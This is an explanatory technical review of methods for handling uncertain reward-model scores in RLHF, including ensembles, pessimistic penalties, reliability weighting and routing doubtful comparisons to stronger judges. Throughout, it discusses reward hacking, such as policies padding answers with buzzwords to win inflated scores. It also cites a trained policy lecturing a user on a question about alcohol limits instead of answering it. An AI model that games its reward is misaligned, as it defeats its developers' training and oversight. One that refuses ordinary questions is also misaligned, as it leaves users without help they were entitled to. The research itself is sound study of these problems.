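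An ensemble's average is more accurate than a single member's score if the members make different mistakes. In the earlier best-of-sixteen example, quality and error both had a standard deviation of 1, and the selected response had an average quality of 1.25. Averaging five reward models with independent errors, without applying any penalty, would cut the error's variance to a fifth and raise the average quality to 1.61. If all five shared half of the error's variance, the average quality would be 1.40.

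To show how much averaging contributed, the table compares Coste and colleagues' win rates for ensembles and single reward models of the same size, all trained on noisy labels.

| Training method | Parameters per reward model | Win rate with the mean | Win rate with the variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
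| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling with the two larger sizes, averaging accounts for about 95% of the gain over an even split. Under PPO, it accounts for less than a tenth of the gain with the smallest reward models and about half with the largest. This difference makes sense if the penalty matters mainly when a policy can move towards responses on which the members disagree, since best-of-n can only choose among responses that the starting model produces. The PPO figures are less certain, though, with standard deviations of around 3.5 percentage points across the single models used for comparison.

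A developer who uses best-of-n sampling could therefore get most of the benefit by averaging a few reward models, without tuning a coefficient. In this trial, performance improved noticeably when the ensemble grew from three members to four, but hardly improved with a fifth.

### Mixing ordinary and worst-case rewards

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used a larger policy, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and measured quality without a gold reward model. Its reward model had five heads on a shared network, each trained on a fifth of the data. Each head predicted a mean and a standard deviation for a response's reward. The score from the head with the smallest standard deviation served as the ordinary reward, and the lowest of the five scores served as the worst case. The policy's training reward was a weighted average of the two.

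The researchers tested the resulting models on 16 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language understanding. The table gives the average accuracy on the 15 that are scored by accuracy. The starting model scored 62.8%.

| Weight on the worst case | After 200 steps | After 800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary reward) | 62.8% | 63.0% |
| 20% | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| 40% | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| 60% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
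| 80% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| 100% | 63.1% | 64.0% |

Yan and colleagues mixed in the ordinary reward because they expected the worst case alone to be too cautious. The model trained on the worst case alone learned more slowly at first, but by 800 steps it was within 0.1 points of the best mixture. The differences among the four most pessimistic settings are too small to rank them. The clearest gap was between the ordinary reward alone and all the other settings, and it was widest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. There, the ordinary reward reduced accuracy from 33.2% to 31.5%, while a 60% weight on the worst case raised it to 36.2%.

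These benchmarks have fixed correct answers, so a policy cannot improve its results by exploiting biases that the reward model shares with a judge. But the reward model learned which responses people prefer in conversation, which is different from what the benchmarks measure. A policy could therefore lose mathematical ability during training without exploiting any error in the reward. The researchers found that taking the lowest score also narrows the range of the rewards, so a KL penalty with the same β holds the policy closer to its starting model. This may account for some of the benefit, but not all of it, because the pessimistic policies improved on the starting model.

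In the trial, training on the mean of the heads' scores gave results between those for the lowest and the highest score, and performance tended to decline late in training. Training on the lowest score beat training on the highest on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Yan and colleagues suggest that following an overrated answer makes a policy worse, while wrongly avoiding a good answer does less harm because a prompt usually has many others the policy can find.

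Another of their experiments supports pessimism less than it first appears to. They replaced each head's score with a random number and trained for 200 steps. Performance fell less when the policy trained on the lowest of the five numbers than when it trained on a single head's number. The lowest of five random draws from a standard normal distribution has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1 for a single draw, so the policy received a less noisy reward. The average of five draws has a standard deviation of 0.45, so by the same reasoning, averaging should have protected the policy even better.

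### A penalty for overlapping scores

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a single network to predict a mean and a standard deviation for each response. The likelihood of a rater's verdict is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over the possible reward gaps. Their penalty depends on how much a response's predicted distribution of rewards overlaps with those of other responses. For two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the overlap is

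√(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²))).

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that are far apart. The uncertainty u of a response is its average overlap with up to 10,000 earlier responses. The policy receives a reward of μ − λu.

The reward model had 8 billion parameters and the policy 3 billion. To measure true quality, the researchers split their preference data in half, trained the reward models on one half and trained a separate judge on the other. With an ordinary reward model, the judge's score began to fall after about 1,500 steps of PPO. An ensemble of five ordinary reward models delayed the fall slightly. With the overlap penalty and λ = 10, the fall began at around 3,000 steps, after a higher peak. By the end, the policy trained on the ordinary reward responded to a question about safe daily alcohol limits with a lecture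 on why the question was inappropriate, while the policy trained with the penalty answered it.

Reward hacking also began at about 1,500 steps with the method of Yan and colleagues, one of the baselines. This counts against the method, although the version tested here produced a less accurate reward model. It chose the better of two chat responses 89.7% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the ordinary reward model.

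The judge in this trial can detect errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half of the data, but not biases that raters in both halves share, such as a preference for long answers.

It is also unclear whether the penalty measures uncertainty about the reward. Suppose every earlier response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and λ is 10.

| Mean of the new response | Standard deviation | Overlap | Reward after the penalty |
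|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | −10.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.52 | −1.2 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.16 | 6.4 |

When the mean is 4, the wider distribution gets the larger penalty, as intended. But the penalty shrinks as a score moves away from the others, so the response with a mean of 8 keeps most of its reward despite its large standard deviation. An overrated response with an unusually high score would also keep most of its reward.

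The training records fit this explanation. Sun and colleagues noticed that measured uncertainty fell sharply between steps 200 and 300, when the reward rose fastest, and took this as a sign that the policy had found a good strategy. But the overlap would also fall if new responses scored higher than earlier ones, whether or not they were better. The penalty may have delayed reward hacking for another reason, by discouraging the policy from settling on one kind of response with similar scores for every prompt.

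The researchers did show that the measure responds to unfamiliar data. It was 48% to 110% higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text than on ordinary English chat. The increase could come from wider predicted distributions, or only from mean scores that lie closer together because the reward model cannot distinguish between the responses.

### Staying near the starting model when scores are uncertain

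Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, left the reward itself alone and made the KL penalty larger where an ensemble disagreed. In the version that Banerjee and colleagues later used, the policy receives

r(x, y) − β · σ²(x, y) · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)),

where σ² is the variance of the response's score. Training keeps shifting probability towards responses with above-average penalised rewards, so it settles when all responses to a prompt have the same penalised reward. If c is that common value, the policy is

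π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp((r − c) / (βσ²)).

Both papers give a formula without c, which is correct only if all the variances are equal or c is zero. Otherwise, adding a constant to every reward would change the formula's answer but not the best policy.

With c = 1 and β = 1, a response that scores 3 becomes 7.4 times as probable if its variance is 1, but only 1.6 times as probable if its variance is 4. A response that scores −1 keeps 14% of its original probability if its variance is 1, and 61% if its variance is 4. The method therefore gives less weight to uncertain scores, whether low or high. This is closer to Smith and Winkler's proposed correction to the mean than to subtracting a penalty.

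In the small 2024 trial, GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews with up to ten tokens (words or parts of words), and an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3 judged the results. The researchers trained 40 policies with each method and adjusted β so that both sets ended up equally far from the starting model. This unusually careful control rules out the possibility that the cautious policies differed only because they stayed closer to the starting model.

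| Policies | Average score | Variance between policies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.060 |
| Variance-weighted KL penalty | 0.22 | 0.012 |

The cautious policies' scores varied less, but their average gain over the starting model was only 0.03 points, compared with 0.15 for ordinary PPO. Banerjee and Gopalan also proved that a simplified version of the method is less likely to produce a policy worse than the starting model, but the opposite seems to hold in their experiments. If the scores were normally distributed, about 39% of the cautious policies would score below the starting model's 0.19, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones, because the cautious policies' average was so close to 0.19.

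Banerjee and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment in 2025 with 80 policies per method, and the loss of quality disappeared. The cautious policies averaged 0.34 and the ordinary ones 0.31, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 5% of the cautious policies did worse than the starting model, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones. One change was that these policies trained on the average score of ten reward heads, whereas each policy in the earlier trial trained on one head's score. It isn't clear whether this explains the different results.

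The 2025 trial also used two newer models, Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). An LLM judge gave each text a range of scores for aesthetic value, from 1 to 100, and the policy received a random number from that range as its reward. The researchers treated the middle of the range as the true score. In all six combinations of model and judge, the cautious policies varied less between training runs, and the average quality was almost identical. The share of policies that did worse than the starting model fell by 5 to 29 percentage points.

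This design tests whether a method copes with random noise in the reward. It cannot test protection against reward hacking, because the noise averages to zero by construction, and if the judge consistently overrated some kind of text, the "true" score would contain the same error. Training also appears to have raised the true score by at most about 0.2 points on the 100-point scale, based on the reported averages, variances and failure rates.

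One result does support the theory that caution helps only when some scores are less reliable than others. When the judge scored from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 100, the uncertainty differed less between responses, and the cautious method's advantage shrank. Ordinary policies had 4.5 times the variance of cautious ones on the 100-point scale, and 1.8 times on the 10-point scale.

### The cost of too large a penalty

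A penalty can improve the policy up to a point and harm it beyond that. Suppose a policy chooses between a familiar response, whose quality and score are both 0, and an unfamiliar one, whose quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model overrates the unfamiliar response by one point on average, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The policy picks the unfamiliar response only if its score is above 0 after the penalty.

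| Penalty on the unfamiliar response | Average quality of the choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 |

The best penalty exactly cancels the average overestimate. A penalty twice that size works no better than no penalty. With a penalty of five points, the policy nearly always chooses the familiar response and learns almost nothing from the reward model.

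In experiments by Sun and colleagues, λ = 0 did slightly better than an ordinary reward model, λ = 10 did much better, and λ = 100 left the policy unable to learn a stable strategy. The scale of the rewards helps explain these results. In the training run whose uncertainty they plotted, most values lay between 0.04 and 0.14, so λ = 10 subtracts 0.4 to 1.4 points. With λ = 100, the same uncertainties would subtract 4 to 14 points, while the judge's score never rose much above 8. They tested only these three coefficients, so the results do not show where the best one lies or how quickly quality falls beyond it.

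Coste and colleagues found their results much less sensitive to λ, with most reasonable values working well. But the right λ depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, so a developer has to find the safe range again for each new reward model, which requires some trusted measure of quality.

The worst-case rule never sets a reward below the lowest score in the ensemble, but a subtracted penalty has no such limit. This may be why the pure worst-case rule did so little harm in the benchmarks of Yan and colleagues, while λ = 100 stopped learning in the other trial. In a much larger ensemble, the worst-case rule could become harmful too.

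*Pessimism's Paradox* tested the common assumption that keeping a policy close to its starting model during training on fixed data makes it safer when it later trains on new responses scored by a reward model. More conservative early training did not make the later stage safer. This kind of caution limits how far the policy moves but does not lower uncertain rewards, so the result provides little evidence about ensemble penalties.

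### A penalty in a commercial recommender

All the trials above used research models. ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok, describes a commercial system with a disagreement penalty in *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), though it recommends products instead of writing text. Its policy chooses and orders the products, videos, livestreams and advertisements that a shopper sees. Three reward models, trained on different parts of the company's records, predict clicks, orders and the value of sales for each complete list. For each of these goals, the reward is

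(mean of the three scores) − 0.01 · (their standard deviation).

The policy samples 32 lists for each request and learns from their relative rewards, much as in GRPO. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also uses uncertainty in GRPO, but it does so for language models and measures uncertainty by the width of a predicted interval instead of an ensemble's disagreement.

In a test on real shoppers, the new system raised the value of sales per user by 2.63% and the rate of repeat purchases by 2.03% compared with the system it replaced. Shoppers' behaviour is a better measure of success than another reward model's score. But the new system differs from the old one in almost every part, including the network that produces the lists, so these gains don't show how much the penalty helped.

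The ByteDance team acknowledges that its comparison of one reward model with three does not isolate the penalty's effect either. The ensemble provides a more accurate average as well as a measure of disagreement. The team also notes that the method cannot correct a bias that all three reward models share.

The penalty's coefficient of 0.01 suggests that it does very little. It reverses the order of two lists for a given goal only if their standard deviations differ by more than 100 times the difference in their means. If one list averages 1.02 and another 1.00, the first would need a standard deviation more than two points larger to rank below the second. Such reversals may happen when the average scores are nearly identical, but most of any benefit from the ensemble probably comes from averaging. Training the same policy again with the coefficient set to zero would show how much the penalty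 contributes.

Language-model developers can avoid learned rewards where rules can check the answer, as DeepSeek did for R1's reasoning tasks. Rules can't check the answers to most of the conversational requests in these trials, so developers must choose between averaging several reward models, penalising their disagreement and relying on the KL penalty alone. Only Coste and colleagues compared all three while choosing β separately for each, and their largest reward models had 1.3 billion parameters.

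## Skipping, down-weighting and passing on uncertain judgements

A pessimistic reward lowers an uncertain score, but the policy still trains on a score from the reward model for every response. A developer can instead give an uncertain score less weight, leave the response out of the update, or get another verdict from a stronger judge or a person. Each option needs a rule for deciding which scores are too uncertain to use as they are.

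### Selective prediction

The simplest rule is for a predictor to give a verdict when its uncertainty is below a threshold and abstain when it is above. Statisticians call this selective prediction, or the reject option, and *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces it to work by Chow in 1957. Two numbers describe the result: the share of cases judged (usually called coverage) and the error rate among those cases (called risk).

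Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 pairs. It makes 25 errors on the 500 pairs it is most certain about, 45 on the next 300 and 90 on the last 200.

| Pairs judged | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 160 | 16% |
| The 800 least uncertain | 70 | 8.8% |
| The 500 least uncertain | 25 | 5% |

The best threshold depends on the penalty for abstaining. If a wrong verdict has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of c, judging a case only when the chance of error is below c minimizes the expected penalty. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) identifies this as Chow's rule. With c at 0.2, the reward model should abstain on the last 200 pairs, where it is wrong 45% of the time.

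Developers can set the confidence threshold so that, with high probability, the error rate on the cases judged stays below a chosen limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, did this for an image classifier that names five possible labels for each picture. With 99.9% probability, the right label would be missing from the five for at most 2% of the pictures judged, and the classifier still judged almost 60% of all pictures. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) applies the same idea to LLM judges. Its method finds a threshold that, with high probability, meets a target the developer picks, such as 90% agreement with the majority of human raters. This guarantees agreement with the raters but not that the judgements are correct. Pairs below the threshold can go to a stronger judge.

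### What an unjudged response earns

When a reward model abstains during reinforcement learning, the policy has already produced a response, and the algorithm still needs a rule for handling it. An image classifier that abstains can pass the image to a person and continue to the next one.

Work on "monitored" decision problems treats an unseen reward as missing rather than zero. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can press a button to see its rewards, but pressing it incurs a penalty. The agent does best to walk to the goal without pressing the button, because the goal is worth the same whether or not the agent sees the reward. For rewards that an agent can never observe, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a worst-case standard, much like the pessimistic rules for ensembles.

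The choice between skipping, down-weighting and passing on an uncertain score matters a lot in GRPO, because each response's advantage depends on the scores of the others. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* gives an example in which a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. One of four responses is short and useful and scores 8. Another pads its advice with bold text and repeated buzzwords, and the reward model, which has seen little like it, scores it 20. The mean of the four scores is 9, so the padded response gets an advantage of +1.66 and the helpful one gets −0.15. Training therefore makes the helpful response less likely, although nothing is wrong with its own score.

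If the reward model abstains on the padded response, the result depends on what replaces the 20. The table gives the advantages, calculated from the figures in the example.

| Treatment of the padded response | Group mean | Advantage, padded | Advantage, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the score of 20 | 9 | +1.66 | −0.15 |
| Leave it out | 5.33 | none | about +1.2 |
| Give it the group's lowest score | about 4.7 | about −0.9 | about +1.5 |
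| Give it 0 | 4 | about −1.3 | about +1.3 |
| Subtract 10 from every score, then give it 0 | −3.5 | about +1.3 | about +0.5 |

The padded response gets a reward of zero in both of the last two rows, but that reward discourages it in one row and makes it the best in the group in the other. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so a developer who assigns a fixed reward to abstentions has to choose it relative to the scores of the other responses.

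Leaving the response out avoids that problem, but it amounts to giving the response an advantage of zero, which is what a response of average quality would get. If the padded response is in fact the worst of the four, it should have received a negative advantage. The same is true of any other bad response that the reward model cannot judge.

Suppose a checker gives right answers +1 and wrong answers −1, and answers it cannot judge get 0. A judged answer that is right with probability p gets 2p − 1 on average, so training favours answers that the checker cannot judge whenever p is below 50%. *TIAR* (2026) derives the same threshold for policies that get zero for answering "I don't know". A reward of −0.5 for unjudged answers would lower the threshold to 25%, and a reward of −1 would remove the incentive. But a reward of −1 would also penalise good responses of a kind the reward model has never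 seen.

### Evidence from answers that ran out of space

Developers have faced a similar choice when training policies on mathematics and code. A response cut off at the length limit has no final answer to check. They can give it a low reward or leave it out of the update, which is called masking.

The case for masking, as *DAPO* (2025) describes it, is that a low reward may punish sound reasoning merely for being long. The problem can be large. In one training run described in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), about 40% of responses hit an 8,000-token limit at the start. The Skywork developers tried several kinds of mask but used none in their final system.

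Masking cut-off responses removes the pressure on a policy to finish within the length limit. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, masking a larger proportion of these responses made the policy's output lengthen faster and settle closer to the limit. Masking 30% of the eligible responses had nearly the same effect on growth as masking all of them, but full masking also led to a rapid decline later in training, which partial masking avoided. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning, found that masking helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens but led to longer responses at 20,000. The model in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) gave more concise answers when its developers penalised cut-off responses instead of masking them, and it performed better even when they later allowed it 64,000 tokens.

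These results show that leaving out unjudged responses can change what a policy produces. They don't show how quickly a policy would drift towards responses that a learned reward model skips, because these policies trained on rule-based checks and longer reasoning is sometimes useful. As a compromise, *DAPO* applies a penalty that grows gradually as a response approaches the length limit. A reward model could similarly reduce a response's reward as its uncertainty about that response approaches the threshold.

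Training rewards can also discourage a judge from abstaining. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge to decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The judge may investigate before deciding, and it gets the lowest reward if it ends without a verdict. This discourages endless investigation, but a guess never earns less than an abstention, however unsure the judge is. To train the judge to abstain when it is unsure, a developer would have to apply Chow's rule and reward an abstention more than a wrong verdict.

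### Reliability weights

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* keeps all four responses and gives unreliable scores less weight. Its method, UARM, starts with a reward model that has quantile heads and is trained on ratings of single responses. It uses the predicted median as the reward, then applies conformal calibration, which adjusts the width of the model's intervals using held-out ratings.

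Suppose the quantiles divide the possible ratings into 20 bins, each meant to hold 5% of the probability. A 90% interval should then need 18 neighbouring bins. To check this, UARM goes through the held-out responses. For each one, it finds the narrowest single bin, then the narrowest block of two neighbouring bins, and so on, and records the number of bins in the first block that contains the true rating. With 99 held-out responses, it takes the 90th smallest count. If that count is 19, the quantiles were slightly too close together, and each new response gets the narrowest block of 19 bins as its interval.

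UARM turns the width of the interval into a noise variance for each response:

noise = (width / 1.645)².

Next, it subtracts the group's average noise from the variance of the group's scores. What remains is the signal, an estimate of how much the true rewards vary. The advantage is

signal / (signal + noise) × (score − group mean) / √signal.

The first factor is the reliability weight, which is near 1 for a precise score and near 0 for a very noisy one. Dividing the full width of the 90% interval by 1.645 makes the noise variance four times too large. For a normal distribution, the interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side, so the division gives two standard deviations instead of one.

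Suppose the padded response in the example has a noise variance of 100 and the other three responses each have a noise variance of 1. The variance of the scores is about 44 and the average noise variance is about 26, so the signal variance is about 18. The padded response's weight is 0.15, and its advantage falls from +1.66 to about +0.40. But the helpful response's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.22. UARM still subtracts the unweighted group mean of 9, which counts the padded response in full. Weighting the mean by reliability would lower it to about 6.1 and make the helpful response's advantage positive.

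A second problem arises when one response is extremely uncertain. If the padded response's noise variance were 200, the average noise would exceed the variance of the scores. UARM would then set the signal to a tiny positive number, which would bring all four advantages close to zero, so the policy would learn almost nothing from the other three responses.

The researchers tested UARM with selective prediction on three datasets of rated responses. They ranked the test responses by uncertainty, kept the least uncertain half and measured how much of the variation in ratings the reward model explained.

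| Dataset | Random half | Best other method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 36% | 53% | 54% |
| UltraFeedback (overall score) | 56% | 77% | 79% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 85% | 96% | 99% |

Most of the gain over a random half came from having some uncertainty estimate, since the best alternative method was within three percentage points of UARM. The researchers also claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking and produces better policies, but their reported experiments cover only the prediction of ratings. They leave broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work, and nobody has yet shown that the weights help a policy.

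### Why a changing policy breaks the guarantee

Conformal calibration guarantees that at least 90% of new ratings will fall inside their intervals. If the new response is exchangeable with the 99 held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, then its count is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Because the proof uses only ranks, this holds for any distribution of ratings and however poor the reward model is.

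The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over the kinds of responses in the held-out set. Suppose 2% of those responses are padded and the intervals miss the true rating of every padded one. The intervals can still reach 90% coverage overall by containing 91.8% of the other ratings. If training then raises the share of padded responses to 80%, only about 18% of ratings will fall inside their intervals. The calibration data would not show this drop, because the policy's new responses are no longer exchangeable with that data.

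The researchers also prove a stronger result, that the intervals become reliable for nearly every kind of response as the calibration set grows. They assume that the reward model's quantiles approach the true ones and that new responses come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Reward hacking on unfamiliar responses violates both assumptions. The researchers acknowledge that severe shifts during training may make UARM less reliable, and they propose recalibrating as the policy changes, which would require fresh ratings throughout training.

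### Dividing a score by its uncertainty

UARM reduces a score's influence on the update relative to the group mean. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, shrinks an action's estimated value towards zero instead. The agent chooses the action with the highest

μ / (1 + λ(α·s₁ + β·s₂)),

where μ is the average value that an ensemble predicts for the action, s₁ is the ensemble's disagreement and s₂ is the disagreement among annotators. The method therefore uses both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and α and β set their relative importance.

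Unlike subtracting a penalty, division never turns a positive value negative. But it makes a negative value less negative, so uncertainty improves a bad action's rank. The ranking also depends on where zero is set, so the formula suits only rewards with a meaningful zero. If the padded response scores 20 and the helpful one 8, and their uncertainty means dividing by 5 and 1.25, the scores become 4 and 6.4, and the helpful response wins. If the developer first subtracts 10 from both scores, they become 2 and −1.6 after division, and the padded response wins.

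Singha tested the method on grid maps where "trap" squares appear to be worth 4 points and the goal is worth 10. On the largest map, an ordinary agent visited traps 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, and the cautious agent visited them 274 times, 93.6% fewer. But the cautious agent averaged only 1.2 points per episode, so it must have missed the goal most of the time, and traps are much easier to avoid for an agent that doesn't pursue the goal.

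The annotators were simulated and designed to disagree about traps. One gave traps a realistic value, one scored them as mildly attractive and one scored them at random. The experiment therefore shows what an agent can do when its uncertainty signal already marks the traps. On the smallest map, the ordinary agent hit the trap 16 times and the full method almost never did. Agents that measured both kinds of uncertainty but did not use them to discount values still hit it about 13 times. This supports Singha's point that estimating uncertainty does little unless it changes the agent's choices.

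### Asking a stronger judge

A second judge can replace a doubtful score with a better one, whereas weights and discounts only reduce the doubtful score's influence. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used a fast reward model for most comparisons and sent the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, which is more accurate but much slower.

The reward model reads two responses together and predicts the difference in their rewards, which avoids the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave undetermined in individual rewards. Its uncertainty works much like that of a Bayesian linear head, starting at 1 and rising as a pair's features get further from those of the training pairs. A pair goes to the stronger judge only if this uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A predicted difference near zero is not enough to send it there, because a stronger judge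 cannot remove real disagreement between raters.

The judge can prefer either response or declare a tie, and its verdict counts as a reward difference of 2, −2 or 0. Narrow and obvious wins both count as 2, which corresponds to 88% of raters agreeing, so the policy trains on them in the same way. Each response's advantage is its average reward difference from the other responses to the prompt.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 6,800 pairs and tested it on two benchmarks. To check whether uncertainty was a good way to choose which pairs to send to the judge, they also sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

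| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

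On RewardBench, sending the judge 42.5% of the pairs gave 86% of the improvement gained by sending all of them. On RM-Bench, whose responses exploit a preference for style over content, sending 44.1% gave 69% of the improvement. Some of the remaining errors are pairs that the reward model was confident about but got wrong, which are not sent to the judge at this threshold.

Uncertain pairs also took the judge longer. When the system sent about a quarter of the RewardBench pairs to the judge, the test took 540 seconds if they were the uncertain ones and 361 seconds if they were random. Sending uncertain pairs still gave better results for the same amount of time. In about 540 seconds, the system reached 90.6% by sending 719 uncertain pairs and 89.1% by sending 1,270 random ones.

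The gains for trained policies were much smaller. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on about 19,000 prompts, with four responses per prompt. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 judged the policy's answers better than a reference model's on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests.

| Training | Pairs sent to the judge | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 24.5% |
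| Reward model alone | 0% | 28.1% |
| Random pairs to the judge | 17.5% | 28.5% |
| Uncertain pairs to the judge | 18.3% | 29.8% |

The confidence intervals extend about two percentage points either way, so a gain of 1.7 points over the reward model alone could be due to chance. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another set of requests, the gain was about one point after correcting for length. On MT-Bench, the average rating rose from 7.65 to 7.71 out of 10, but sending 6.4% of pairs at random also gave 7.71. The results mostly show gains, but a reward model that scores better on benchmarks has not clearly produced a better policy here.

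The reward model in this system did not learn from the judge's verdicts. If the policy moves further from the training data, more pairs will exceed the threshold and the cost will rise. The researchers suggest training the reward model on the new verdicts and sending the most uncertain pairs to people.

### Choosing what to ask people

Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models on simulated robot tasks and Atari games. They sampled ten times as many pairs of clips as they could show to raters, then chose the pairs on which the models' predicted preferences varied most. They called this method a crude approximation and reported that it did worse than choosing pairs at random on some tasks. Their result is consistent with Gleave and Irving's later failure to beat random choice with language models.

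Collecting new comparisons as the policy changed was more important. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so rallies went on almost endlessly. New comparisons of the agent's own play prevent this because they cover the behaviour that the reward model is currently scoring.

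*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of choosing response pairs on a larger scale. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, an ensemble estimated their rewards and uncertainties, and a selection rule picked two for an LLM judge to compare. The researchers used these comparisons to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

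| Rule for choosing the pair | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest gap if the estimates err in its favour | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The researchers regard differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was clearly worse than random for the policy and about equal for the reward model. Choosing pairs that might have a large gap in quality was better for both. With that approach, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better policies than 60,000 randomly chosen ones. The advantage depended partly on the training method, because large sets of random pairs did much better with two alternatives to DPO.

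Melikidze and colleagues explain that a large reward gap between two responses gives a clearer label than a choice between similar ones. But when the rewards are equally uncertain, the formula for the most uncertain preference always picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap, whose label is the noisiest. This is because the formula selects for the widest range between the highest and lowest plausible probability that one response wins. If the reward gap could be one point higher or lower than estimated, the range is 27% to 73% for an estimated gap of 0, but only 88% to 98% for an estimated gap of 3.

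A better rule would choose the question whose answer is expected to provide the most information, as Christiano and colleagues recognised. How much an answer provides depends on the rater as well as the reward model. Suppose half of an ensemble gives response A a 90% chance of winning and the other half gives it 10%. A careful rater's verdict would provide 0.53 of the one bit needed to settle which half is right. If the pair concerns drug interactions and the rater is a layperson who guesses on 80% of such pairs, her verdict would provide only 0.02 bits. She would provide six times as much information by judging an easier pair on which the two halves predict 70% and 30%.

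The pairs with the highest uncertainty may often be the ones that raters find hardest, since unfamiliar subjects and subtle differences are difficult for both reward models and raters. The longer judging times in the routing experiment suggest that this is true of AI judges. Christiano and colleagues suspected that people had a similar difficulty with the Atari game Qbert. Their agent failed to pass the first level after training on human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used an LLM judge throughout, so its results don't show how often people would have struggled.

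Discarding "can't tell" answers also leaves the ensemble's disagreement unchanged, so the selection rule can keep choosing similar pairs that the same raters decline to judge. A developer can avoid this by recording which kinds of questions raters abstain on and sending later questions of those kinds to a specialist.

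## Errors that all the judges share

Most methods that lower an ensemble's scores, down-weight them or pass them to a stronger judge use disagreement between members to find the doubtful ones. If every member makes the same mistake about a response, there is no disagreement, so the score is used unchanged and the response never reaches a stronger judge. The policy then learns to produce more bad responses if the judges all approve of them, or to stop giving good ones if the judges all reject them.

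### Flaws that every member rewarded

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models with 220 million to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The five members of a "finetune ensemble" shared one pretrained model, while those of a "pretrain ensemble" each came from a separate pretraining run. A larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons, graded the results. The table shows how often the response that the 3-billion-parameter reward models chose in best-of-n sampling scored higher than a response from the starting model.

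| Reward | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretrain ensemble, lowest score | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Pretraining the reward models separately helped more than doing their reward training separately. Pessimism did no better than the plain mean here, except on summaries with the smallest reward models, where it did slightly better.

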